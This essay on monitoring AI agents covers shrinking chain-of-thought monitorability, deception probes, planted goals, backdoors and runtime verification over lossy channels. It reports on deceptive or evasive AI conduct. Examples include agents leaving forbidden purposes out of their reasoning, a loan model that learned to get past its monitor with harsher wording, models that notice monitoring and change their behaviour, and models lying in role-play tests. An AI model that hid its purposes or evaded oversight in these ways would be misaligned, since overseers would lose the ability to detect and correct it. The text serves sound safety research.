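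The decline also complicates the evidence that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI's examples are visible actions, such as using a secret key without permission, so less informative reasoning probably does not explain the whole difference. But if a monitor looking for hidden sales purposes raised half as many flags after an upgrade, the shop could not tell whether the agent had fewer such purposes or had stopped mentioning them.

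Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, but that its reasoning remains legible and informative. Argon has no more control over its reasoning text than Gemini 3.1 Pro at similar text lengths. Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview, but only with the most effective prompt. The companies use different tests, so these reports do not show whose reasoning text is most informative.

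### Accidental grading

A developer may accidentally expose reasoning text to its graders. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, collects several cases that Anthropic disclosed. In its risk report on Claude Mythos, Anthropic said that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning texts to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's texts, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding this smaller error.

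OpenAI disclosed similar accidents in the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

These accidents are weaker evidence of harm than an experiment with a deliberate penalty, because a grader that sees the text may barely use it in scoring, and an error may affect too few attempts to change the model much. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises the possibility that accidental grading gave Claude models their greater control over their reasoning, but this is a guess. The accidents do show that a grader may read the text even when a company's policy is not to grade it.

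### Protecting the channel

The most direct safeguard is to remove the reasoning text from each transcript before a grader sees it. The agent then can't raise its score by making its reasoning look better, and the developer can still read the text to find problems. However, a developer that finds a sales purpose in the text can't simply penalize it. It has to correct the cause, for instance by removing the reward for later sales. OpenAI's policy is still to avoid grading reasoning text during reinforcement learning, and it says it is improving its processes to prevent accidental grading.

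Separation does not stop training on the output from affecting the reasoning text, because the reward still reinforces whatever reasoning came before a successful answer. It also does not help if the model no longer needs the text, so a developer also has to measure what the text still reveals.

In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part safety case that a developer could make before relying on reasoning text. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The first part of Schulz's argument would show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without reasoning text. The second would show that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the text makes possible.

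The first part becomes harder to defend as models such as Astra do more of their reasoning without text. A developer might show that a model can't plan an elaborate cyberattack without writing, but could hardly show that a support agent needs to write to have a sales purpose. A safety case could therefore succeed for severe harms without establishing whether an agent follows the ticket rule.

Davies and Bearman's proposal, updated in November 2026, would have developers publish five kinds of information:

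- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning text and check relevant details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how the model does on several kinds of faithfulness test
- what share of harmful behaviours a monitor misses
- how much the text improves monitoring compared with actions alone

They want faithfulness results from before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether those stages reduced faithfulness. They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that all three fully disclosed the fifth item but only partly disclosed the other four.

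Greenblatt and others want developers to report a property of a model's architecture called "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation the model can do without readable intermediate steps. Outsiders would then have a warning when a new design needs less text, even if its reasoning text still looks normal.

A customer would learn from disclosure that a channel has become less informative, but disclosure would not reverse the decline. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI's report on Astra attracted considerable criticism and that the company released the model anyway. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not yet specified the limit.

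### An assumption about one model

Monitorability in Bollig's formal sense depends on which runs the agent can produce, and further training can make new runs possible. If the agent always wrote down any second purpose before training but sometimes omits it afterward, the new system model includes runs in which *other* is true and *stated* is false. The monitor can then no longer soundly return "satisfied", even though neither the rule nor the monitor has changed.

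The shop can't detect the problem from the monitor's own records, so it has to repeat its tests on the new agent, using tickets on which it gave the agent a second goal.

A specification that relies on G(other → stated) should therefore name the agent for which the shop tested it and record the model version, the reasoning effort and whether the monitor reads the raw text or a summary. A lower effort setting can shorten the text as much as a new model can. Reasoning summaries can also be missing, as up to 80 per cent were on long simulated cyber tasks when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra.

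OpenAI has published data and code for many of its monitorability tests and added results to the system cards of several older models, which makes it easier to compare one version with the next. The shop would still need its own tests for sales purposes. Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha (2026) found in *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* that models can sometimes infer that a monitor is reading their reasoning and change their behaviour, so even a good result may not carry over to real tickets.

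If the supplier updates the model without notice, the shop won't know when to repeat its tests. The shop should ask for a version that won't change or a warning before each update, and return "inconclusive" instead of "satisfied" until it has tested the new version.

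## The view that internal activations should count as an observation

On the fourth view, the monitor should also read the agent's internals, because a purpose that shapes what the agent does must have some effect there, even if the agent never writes it down. This is clearly right for some programs, because their programmers made them store beliefs and intentions as data.

### Programs that store their intentions

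Like Singh, Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, held that nobody yet knew how to attribute FIPA-style beliefs and intentions to programs. He replaced belief with a kind of knowledge that he could define for any program. An agent's local state is the line of the program it has reached, together with the contents of its memory. The agent knows p if p is true in every state of the system that would leave its local state as it is now. This is close to Bollig's definition of what an observer knows, with the agent's memory in place of the observer's log. An agent may then inform another of p only if it knows p:

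G(inform p → K p)

To test a program, a verifier derives a logical description of its possible runs from the code and proves that the rule follows. Wooldridge's example has eight lines, slightly simplified here:

```
0: x := 5
1: if x = 5, go to 3
2: inform: x is not 5
3: promise: no message "x > 6" until x = 7
4: if x > 6, go to 7
5: x := x + 1
6: go to 4
7: inform: x > 6
```

The message in line 2 would be false, but the program always skips it. The loop raises x to 7 before the program reaches line 7, and a program knows the values of its own variables, so it knows that the message it sends there is true. The program also keeps its promise, and the verifier can establish all this before the program sends any messages.

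Wooldridge's rule is stricter than a sincerity requirement, because an agent can know only what is true. If a support agent tells a customer that her refund has gone through after the refund tool wrongly reported success, its message is honest but breaks the rule. The agent's memory would be the same whether or not the money had moved, so it does not know that the refund went through. A rule that separates mistakes from lies has to refer to the agent's beliefs, which can be false.

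Some programming languages provide them. In a belief-desire-intention language, a programmer writes an agent as a set of beliefs, goals and plans, and the agent chooses among its plans as its beliefs change. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, built a verification tool for such languages. One of their examples is a cleaning robot, whose intention looks roughly like this in memory:

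| Commitment behind the step | Planned step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Go to room 1 | Room 1 is dirty |
| Clean | Vacuum room 1 | None |

The robot's reason for going to room 1 is an entry in a table, so anyone with access to its memory can look it up.

The tool extends temporal logic with statements about these data. B(agent, p) means that p follows from the agent's stored beliefs. I(agent, p) means that p is one of its goals and that it has selected a plan that can achieve it. A(agent, a) means that the latest action to change the environment was a, and that this agent took it. With these, the shop could write a version of the ticket rule:

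G(A(agent, read) → not I(agent, sale))

This version is too strict, because it also flags an agent that intends to make a sale but reads this record only for a refund. The stored table contains the missing link between a step and the commitment behind it, but the tool's property language has no operator for it, so someone would have to add one.

A model checker explores every state the program can reach, so a positive result covers all possible runs. This can take a lot of computing time. In a small system of bidding agents, the tool explored only 79 states to confirm that one of two agents would eventually intend to do a task. A program with two rubbish-collecting robots required exploring 23,655 states, which took nine hours, and in other tests the number of states grew exponentially as the researchers added agents.

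In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) proved by hand a property of the beliefs of agents written in AgentSpeak, a language of this kind. If two agents both have three particular plans, and one adopts the goal of sharing a belief with the other, both will eventually hold the belief and believe that the other holds it. The proof assumes that the agents accept each other's requests and have no other plans that interfere.

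Vieira and colleagues also point out a limit of such proofs. If a company wraps an old program in an agent shell so that it can exchange messages with other agents, nobody can prove anything about the program's beliefs, because nothing defines when it has a belief. A language model inside an agent framework is in the same position. The framework may have a "goal" field that contains "resolve the ticket", and a monitor can read that field with complete reliability. But the model chooses the actions, and it may have read the record for some other goal.

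### How a linear probe works

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. No programmer defined any of them to mean "intention", so researchers have to find out by experiment what the resulting activations indicate. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which works in five steps:

1. **Read the activations.** The researcher picks a layer of the network. At each token, the activations there form a list of numbers, h. In GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, the list has 2,880 entries.
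2. **Compute a score.** The probe has its own list of numbers, w, and a constant, b. It multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adds up the results and adds b. The score is w·h + b.
3. **Fit the probe to labelled examples.** The researcher collects texts labelled "deceptive" or "honest" and adjusts w and b until deceptive texts score high and honest ones low.
4. **Average over tokens.** The probe gives a score for every token, and the average is the score for the whole text.
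5. **Set a threshold.** The researcher runs the probe on honest texts and picks a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, for instance 1 per cent.

With three activations instead of thousands, suppose h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) and b = −1. The score is

0.4 − 0.1 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.5

If the next three tokens score −0.3, 1.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, and a threshold of 0.35 would flag the text. Averaging reduces the effect of odd scores on single tokens, but it can also hide a brief signal. If ten tokens in a 400-token text score 3 and the rest score −0.5, the average is still about −0.4.

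For the ticket rule, the probe gives the monitor a new visible proposition, *flagged*, which is true at a read if the probe's score before that read exceeds the threshold. A "violated" verdict requires the assumption G(flagged → other), and a "satisfied" verdict requires G(other → flagged). The proposition *stated* needed the corresponding assumptions for the reasoning text.

Apart from rounding, a network's weights and the text it has processed completely determine its activations, which is how a probe differs from a further page of the log. If the same model processes exactly the same text twice, including its instructions and its own reasoning, any probe gives the same scores both times. If the agent writes the same words in run A, the honest refund, and in run B, the one with the hidden sales purpose, its activations can differ only if the two runs come from models with different weights,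 or if the text in run B included something the monitor did not see, such as an instruction to look for sales. A probe helps work out what a given set of weights does with a given text. Nobody can read that off the weights directly, so the shop can still learn something new from the result.

### What deception probes have detected

Most probes for hidden intentions look for deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments that language models had written about factual questions. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion weights, but they were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and more than 90 per cent of the time on versions trained to reason. Probes on the middle layers did best.

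Boxo and colleagues also removed directions from the activations one at a time and checked whether a new probe could still detect deception. New probes still worked after 20 directions had been removed in one model and nearly 100 in others. These models therefore have no single "deception" signal, and two probes with equal scores may be detecting different signals.

Overall accuracy does not measure how many breaches a probe catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. For example, *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools under pressure, includes a probe for falsification that scores a randomly chosen run with falsification above one without it about 98 per cent of the time. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification when the threshold was set so that 2 per cent of neutral turns triggered an alarm, but only 18.9 per cent when the threshold was set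 so that 1 per cent did.

Results were weaker when the target also included concealment and equivocation. The combined detector caught 35.9 per cent of cases at the 2 per cent setting, and most of those cases were falsification. This matters for the agent that uses true sentences to hide a rejected refund, because it falsifies nothing.

The agent in this experiment was a Gemini model, but the researchers fed records of its runs to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. Those activations depend only on the recorded text and the second model's weights, so the probe must give two runs with the same record the same score. The method may be a good way to label text, but it does not observe the agent's own computation.

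Probes also need to work on situations that their training examples did not cover. Researchers often produce those examples with a pair of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes can pick up accidental features of the examples and flag honest answers even in simple cases. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. One improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the usual measure, on which 1 is perfect, by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. They advise organizations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for that.

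*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally written examples learned shortcuts and failed after trivial changes to the text. Rewriting the training examples in four styles made the probes work on styles that were not in the training data. The shop should therefore train a probe on tickets from rude, chatty and confused customers, and hold out some styles for testing. A probe can also lose accuracy when the model is trained against it.

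The same paper found that its probes responded to whether the model was working under deceptive instructions, even when its answer was correct. This is a fault in a detector of false statements, but it is useful for enforcing a ban on trying to deceive, because a failed attempt also breaks the ban. Natarajan and colleagues similarly concluded that the instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive more than the content of the answers. In both cases, however, the intent came from an instruction in the prompt, which a monitor could read without a probe. The results do not show that the probe would respond to a purpose the agent acquired in training.

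### Decoding an agent's map and its next moves

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared what an agent's behaviour and its activations each show about how it pursues a goal. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid with walls. It received the whole grid as text before each move.

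The researchers first looked only at behaviour. The agent chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. An observer could infer from this that the agent wanted the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

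An agent may make a wrong move because it isn't pursuing the goal, or because it is pursuing the goal with an inaccurate representation of the grid. To distinguish these cases, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct that representation. Given the agent's activations and the coordinates of each square, a probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

A linear probe correctly decoded 39.1 per cent of the squares on a medium-sized grid, while a small neural network decoded 75.7 per cent. Anyone who tried only linear probes would have concluded that the model had hardly any internal map of the grid. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they often missed walls.

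The researchers then worked out the best move on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent on average were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of interest in the goal. The figure calls for some caution because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck. The match improved when the researchers accepted any move that suited one of several likely positions, but counting more moves as correct also makes a match more likely.

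They also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves. What the probes could find depended on when they looked:

| What the probe decoded | Before the agent reasoned | After it reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move (25% by guessing) | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Before the agent reasoned, the best probe also predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So a monitor may predict an agent's plan over several steps better from early activations, but it should use late ones to predict the next action.

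Decoded beliefs could fix a weakness in the planning audit by Tschantz and colleagues. The method produced a wrong verdict against the agent that opened the wrong Maria Lopez's record, because the audit had no access to the agent's beliefs. A probe showing that the agent believed the record was the right customer's would correct that error. But in the probing experiment, the researchers gave the agent its goal in the prompt, and the probes showed where the agent thought the goal square was. The study did not test whether probes could reveal that an agent heading to that square also wanted something else.

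### Where the labels would come from

Before the shop can rely on a probe, it has to measure how often the probe is right, using runs in which the agent certainly had another purpose and runs in which it certainly did not. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that no such examples yet exist for strategic deception, by which they mean systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Labelling a run as strategic deception requires a claim about what the model believed and wanted, which is what the probe is supposed to reveal.

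They point out that a stick insect misleads birds by looking like a twig, but it isn't trying to do anything. An opossum plays dead by reflex when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe, and he would play differently if he expected something else. Only the poker player is a good example for a detector of strategic deception, and language models may often be closer to the opossum. For instance, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and it probably responds to the name without wanting Alice to believe anything.

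A model that assessed loan applications is harder to classify. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have planned to hide its reason each time, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. The summaries could be the same either way, so a tester would not know whether a deception probe should respond to them.

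Role-play makes labelling harder still, because the model may be writing a character who lies, as an author does, without lying to anyone itself. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility under the White House and must decide whether to tell the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked it who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

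Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a test that Goldowsky-Dill and others used in 2025 to evaluate linear probes for strategic deception. In the test, a model plays a trading bot, trades on a confidential tip and then has to answer its boss's questions about the trade. If the model treats the scene as fiction, a probe that responds to it may be detecting that the model is playing a dishonest character.

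A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said that it was Qwen and rarely dropped the claim under ordinary questioning. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the role more easily. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, a tester who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be training a probe on sincere mistakes.

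With animals, researchers can usually assume some goals, such as finding food, and infer beliefs from what the animal does. They can't confidently assume a language model's goals, so both its goals and beliefs are unknown. In a plain conversation, a model also does little except talk, which leaves few actions to compare with its words.

Testers could label a run deceptive whenever the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models but incomplete. A run in which the model deceived without writing that it intended to would be labelled honest, so the test could not show whether a probe detects deception or only that the model has written about it. A probe that detects only the writing would flag just the breaches that the shop could already find by reading the reasoning.

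Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show whether probes work on real strategic deception. They note that the same problem affects other methods, such as asking the model whether it lied. They are more hopeful about agents, because an agent can act in ways that contradict what it says. If the support agent tells its supervisor that it has no interest in sales but keeps copying purchase histories into a file of leads, its conduct gives the tester a reason to label the denial false.

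### Models with planted goals

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by putting the goal into the model themselves. One method is to train the model on many documents written to present an invented fact as true, in the hope that it comes to believe the fact. Smith and colleagues say several projects have used this method with good results, including a 2025 study by Marks and others on auditing models for hidden objectives.

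But the training does not always implant the belief. Smith and colleagues cite work by Slocum and others in which it sometimes failed, more often when the belief was implausible. To find out whether it had worked, the researchers had to question the model and watch its behaviour, just as they would with a belief that nobody had planted. Checking is harder if researchers also train the model to keep the belief secret. They might get around this by planting a belief that shows in the model's behaviour. In one such experiment, a model learned to believe that its user was of a particular gender and never to say so, but the belief still affected its answers.

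To build a test for run B, the shop's supplier could train one copy of the support agent to collect sales leads without mentioning them, and leave another unchanged. On tickets about opening hours, the first copy should open more records than the second, which would confirm that it had acquired the goal. The supplier would then give both copies tickets about duplicate charges, which require reading the record anyway, and check whether the probe could tell the copies apart. It would also need a third copy with the same amount of training on something harmless. If the probe flagged that copy too, it would be detecting extra training rather than a sales purpose.

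Researchers can also use planted behaviour to measure how much access to a model's internals helps an investigator. In *AuditBench* (2026), an investigator agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines models with hidden behaviours. It makes 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. Some tools only change how the investigator prompts the model or samples its answers, while others read or alter activations. Because the researchers know each model's hidden behaviour, they can count how often the investigator finds it with each set of tools.

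Success with planted goals may not carry over to goals that nobody planted. Hubinger and others trained models to misbehave only when a certain phrase appeared, and follow-up research suggests the models may have been carrying out a simple conditioned response. A probe could easily detect that response and still miss a purpose that developed gradually while a model learned thousands of different tasks.

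A purpose of that sort may not have a consistent internal sign. Smith and colleagues compare it with a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack. The program need not represent the attack internally, because a search for good moves can find it again each time. An opponent could predict the attacks from past games, but a probe trained to find an "attack" signal inside the program might find none. Smith and colleagues do not think language models work quite this way. The example shows only that behaviour can look purposeful without any one internal state behind it. A test with planted goals can therefore show that a probe misses some breaches, but a perfect result would not establish G(other → flagged) for the agent the shop actually uses.

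### Whether the signal affects the action

Suppose a probe gives high scores whenever the support agent reads a record with a sale in mind. It might be detecting that purpose, or only the topic, because tickets that offer a chance to sell something tend to mention products. A probe that detected only the topic would do well in tests but then flag an innocent agent whenever a customer asked about an upgrade.

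Researchers can test for this by changing the activations and watching what the agent does. In activation patching, they run the model on two slightly different texts and copy activations from one run into the other. If the copied activations carry information the model uses, its behaviour should change to match. Arghal and colleagues describe earlier research on a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. That research found that the model's internal picture of the board influenced its predictions.

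Arghal and colleagues' preliminary attempt at a causal test mostly failed. They copied activations between runs on grids that differed in where the agent or the goal square was. The agent's choice of move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the move. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where their probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The probes had decoded real information about the grid, but the experiment did not show that the agent used it in that form, and they leave the causal question open.

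Smith and colleagues note that a deception signal could be a by-product, much as stress can reveal a human liar without being necessary for the lie. Such a signal can be useful, but it may be absent in new situations even if it accompanied the purpose in tests. A signal that the agent needs in order to act on the purpose should be more likely to persist. If a causal test shows that the probe detects a signal of this kind, the shop has a reason to expect the probe to keep working when the tickets change.

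Even a causal test could not rule out the sales purpose in run B. If someone with access to the model removed the signal for that purpose, the agent would still read the record, since the refund requires it. The test could be more informative on tickets where the agent reads records it does not need. If removing the signal stopped those reads and the agent still handled refunds normally, the signal was probably part of the cause of the reads, and the shop could give more weight to the same signal in run B.

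### Access to the model

All of this requires someone who can read the activations while the agent works. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, argues that tests with access to a model's weights can often find backdoors that tests of its answers miss. It recommends that developers run both kinds of test at every stage of training. A shop that rents its model cannot read the activations itself. It could run its logs through a model with public weights, as in *AgentDecept*, but that would show how the other model processes the text, not why the shop's agent read the record.

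The supplier could run the probe and return a score with each tool call. The shop would depend on the supplier for the probe, the examples behind it and the threshold. It could still check the probe by comparing scores for extra reads with scores for ordinary ones on its test tickets with notes about sales leads. Some of those notes should mention sales but forbid the agent to look for leads, since a probe that flags those as well is probably responding to the topic. A model update can change what each activation indicates, so the supplier would have to validate or retrain the probe after each one.

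## What verdicts an unreliable channel can support

Even a validated probe sometimes errs, as does the labeller that reads the reasoning text, and the messages that carry their results to the monitor can go missing. Engineers who monitor remote machines have studied missing messages for years. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) gives the example of the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data reach Earth out of order and whose low-priority messages may arrive days late. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia warn that nobody can assume a sensor in a nuclear system reports every event.

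### Faults that change a verdict

Kauffman and colleagues model four faults, in which a channel loses an event, repeats it, swaps it with its neighbour, or corrupts it into a different event. A requirement is immune to a fault if, for every log, the monitor reaches the same verdict with or without the fault. A requirement is monitorable over a faulty channel only if it is monitorable over a perfect one and immune to the channel's faults.

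The rule F close requires the agent to eventually close the ticket. Reordering does not affect the verdict, because the monitor returns "satisfied" when *close* arrives, wherever it comes in the log. Loss can affect it, because if the channel drops *close*, the monitor stays at "inconclusive" even though the agent closed the ticket. But if the channel only loses events, any *close* that arrives must have happened. Kauffman and colleagues call "satisfied" a trustworthy verdict in this case, meaning that the monitor returns it over the faulty channel only if it would also have returned it over a perfect one.

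When a channel can lose events, one trustworthy verdict is about the best that monitoring can provide. Kauffman and colleagues find that the only requirements fully immune to loss are those on which a monitor could never reach a definite verdict anyway. They also prove that a requirement immune to one fault of a given kind is immune to any number of them. But if losing one event can change the verdict, the requirement is not immune even on a link that loses only one event in a million, because the lost event might be one that changes the verdict.

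### One trace with each fault

The rule over the reasoning text was G(read → not stated), where *stated* means that the agent has adopted another purpose in its text and has not dropped it since. Suppose the agent opens a ticket and writes that it will look for an upgrade to sell. It then finds that the shop's policy forbids this and writes that it is giving up the idea. If it then reads the record and refunds the duplicate charge, it has kept the rule, because it dropped the other purpose before reading the record.

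| Fault | What the monitor receives | Text formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | {open, adopted} {policy, dropped} {read} {refund} | Not violated |
| Repetition | {open, adopted} {policy, dropped} {policy, dropped} {read} {refund} | Not violated |
| Loss | {open, adopted} {read} {refund} | Violated |
| Reordering | {open, adopted} {read} {policy, dropped} {refund} | Violated |
| Corruption | {open, adopted} {policy} {read} {refund} | Violated |

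Three of the four faults produce a false accusation. Loss does so here because the missing entry would have cleared the agent, whereas missing evidence normally protects a suspect. In general, a verdict of "violated" is trustworthy over a lossy channel only if adding events to a log can never undo a violation. The ban on exports meets this condition because nothing undoes an export. The text formula does not, because adding an entry with *dropped* can turn a violation into compliance. The shop could make its formula safe against loss by ignoring *dropped*, but the formula would then flag every agent that considered a sale and decided against it.

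A monitor can do better if it can detect that something is missing. Kauffman and colleagues assume that it has information only about which faults are possible, not where they occurred. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) describes a system in which numbered messages let the monitor determine that nothing happened in a given interval. If the support agent's steps are numbered, a log with steps 1, 3 and 4 has a gap, and the monitor can return "inconclusive" instead of reporting a violation. In *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020) construct monitors that raise no false alarms on incomplete streams.

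### Counting events and cross-checking channels

A monitor can also demand more evidence than it would need over a perfect channel. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, introduce a logic, EDMon, for working out how much more. It adds to temporal logic an operator for what a channel may have done to a message and another for what the events sent so far already guarantee. Write F≥k B for "B happens at least k times", and ⟨corˡ⟩ A for "the monitor has received a message in which A is true, over a channel that may have corrupted up to l events". One of their theorems is:

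⟨corˡ⟩ F≥(k+l) B → F≥k B

If the channel may have corrupted up to l events, the monitor must receive k + l occurrences of B to be sure that at least k happened. For example, if at most two entries are corrupted, a monitor that sees three exports in the log can conclude that the agent exported at least once. Ferguson and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition is enough.

Clearing the agent is harder. With the same channel, a log with no exports proves only that the agent exported at most twice. So if even one corruption is possible, no log can prove that the agent never exported, however long and clean it is.

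Another channel can help if it fails in a different way. Suppose one channel may swap a single pair of neighbouring events and a second may corrupt a single event. Both deliver *open*, *read*, *refund*. If the first channel had swapped two of these events, both reports would contain two wrong entries, but the second channel can corrupt only one. The monitor can therefore trust *open* and *read*. It cannot be sure of *refund*, because the first channel might have swapped it with the next event. Ferguson and colleagues prove that, for sequences of any length, the monitor can trust every entry but the last, which it could not do with either channel alone.

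### Where the analogy with reasoning text breaks

When a sender numbers messages before transmitting them, the receiver can tell from a missing number that the link dropped one. A purpose that the agent never wrote down has no such marker, so the reasoning text looks complete without it.

A radio link usually drops packets regardless of their content, but a trained model's omissions may depend on content. Suppose an agent has 1,000 purposes to state over a month, and 50 of them are forbidden sales purposes. A link that loses 5 per cent of statements at random would lose two or three of those 50, so the monitor would catch about 95 per cent of the breaches. An agent that omits 5 per cent of its purposes might omit all 50 if training penalized mentions of sales, and the monitor would then catch none. The shop therefore can't use the omission rate it measures on harmless purposes to estimate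 the rate for forbidden ones.

The usual repairs for an unreliable channel, such as repeating each message, also fail when the omissions are not random. If a link loses a fifth of its messages at random, sending each one twice cuts the loss to 4 per cent, but asking an agent twice for its purpose will not help if it leaves out the same thing both times.

The strict definitions of immunity and trustworthiness still hold, because they already allow for the loss of the most important event. Kauffman and colleagues also suggest that engineers define narrower faults from what they know about a channel, such as a protocol that may lose low-priority messages but never high-priority ones. The shop could do this for its agent. Suppose tool calls always reach the monitor, *adopted* may be lost from any step, and *dropped* is never lost. Losing *adopted* can hide a violation of the text formula but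 can't create one, so "violated" is trustworthy again. The shop would still need evidence that its agent behaves this way, and that what the agent writes about its purpose is true.

### What a flag means

The labeller and the probe are channels too, because each turns the agent's text or activations into propositions for the monitor. Their typical fault is corruption, and there is no upper limit on how many steps they may get wrong. The counting theorem therefore gives no number of flags that would prove a breach. The shop can instead measure error rates, which vary widely between tasks for both text monitors and probes.

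Consider an invented case. One run in 1,000 has a forbidden sales purpose. A monitor that reads the reasoning text flags 95 per cent of these runs and 1 per cent of the others. In a million runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purpose | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| No forbidden purpose | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged runs are breaches, or about 8.7 per cent. The monitor is right about 99 per cent of runs of both kinds taken together, and yet more than nine in ten of its accusations are false, because honest runs are so much more common. With p for the share of runs that have the forbidden purpose, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the calculation is

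P(forbidden purpose, given a flag) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Of the 989,060 runs without a flag, 50 are breaches. The absence of a flag therefore lowers the probability of a breach from 0.1 per cent to about 0.005 per cent, a twentieth of the original figure.

Suppose a new version of the agent writes less about its purposes, so the monitor detects only 20 per cent of breaches. It then misses 800 breaches in a million runs, and the risk of a breach in an unflagged run is about 0.08 per cent, only slightly below the 0.1 per cent risk for all runs. The shop would not notice this from day to day, because nearly all the flags were already false alarms and their number falls only from 10,940 to 10,190.

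### Adding a second channel

Suppose the supplier also provides an activation probe that flags 80 per cent of the runs with a forbidden purpose and 2 per cent of the rest. If its errors are independent of the text monitor's, both channels flag 760 of the breaches (950 × 0.8) and about 200 of the honest runs (9,990 × 0.02). A run with two flags is then a breach with probability 760 / 960, or about 79 per cent, so the two channels together provide fairly strong evidence even though each is weak alone.

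Most of that gain depends on the two channels' false alarms being independent. The text monitor and the probe may both react to mentions of products, for instance, so that a customer's innocent question about upgrades sets off both. In the table, each channel's error rates stay fixed, and only the overlap between their false alarms changes.

| Share of the text monitor's false alarms that the probe repeats | Honest runs with two flags, per million | Probability of a breach after two flags |
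|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 200 | 79% |
| 10% | 999 | 43% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 13% |
| 100% | 9,990 | 7% |

In the last row, a flag from both the text monitor and the probe is weaker evidence of a breach than a flag from the text monitor alone, because requiring both flags excludes some of the real breaches but none of the false alarms.

Shared misses also make the absence of an alarm weaker evidence that no breach occurred. If their errors were independent, the two channels together would miss 1 per cent of breaches. If the probe also misses every breach that the text monitor misses, they miss 5 per cent, and the shop detects no more breaches than it would with the text monitor alone. This could easily happen if the probe's training labels came from reasoning text, since the probe might then detect only purposes that agents write down.

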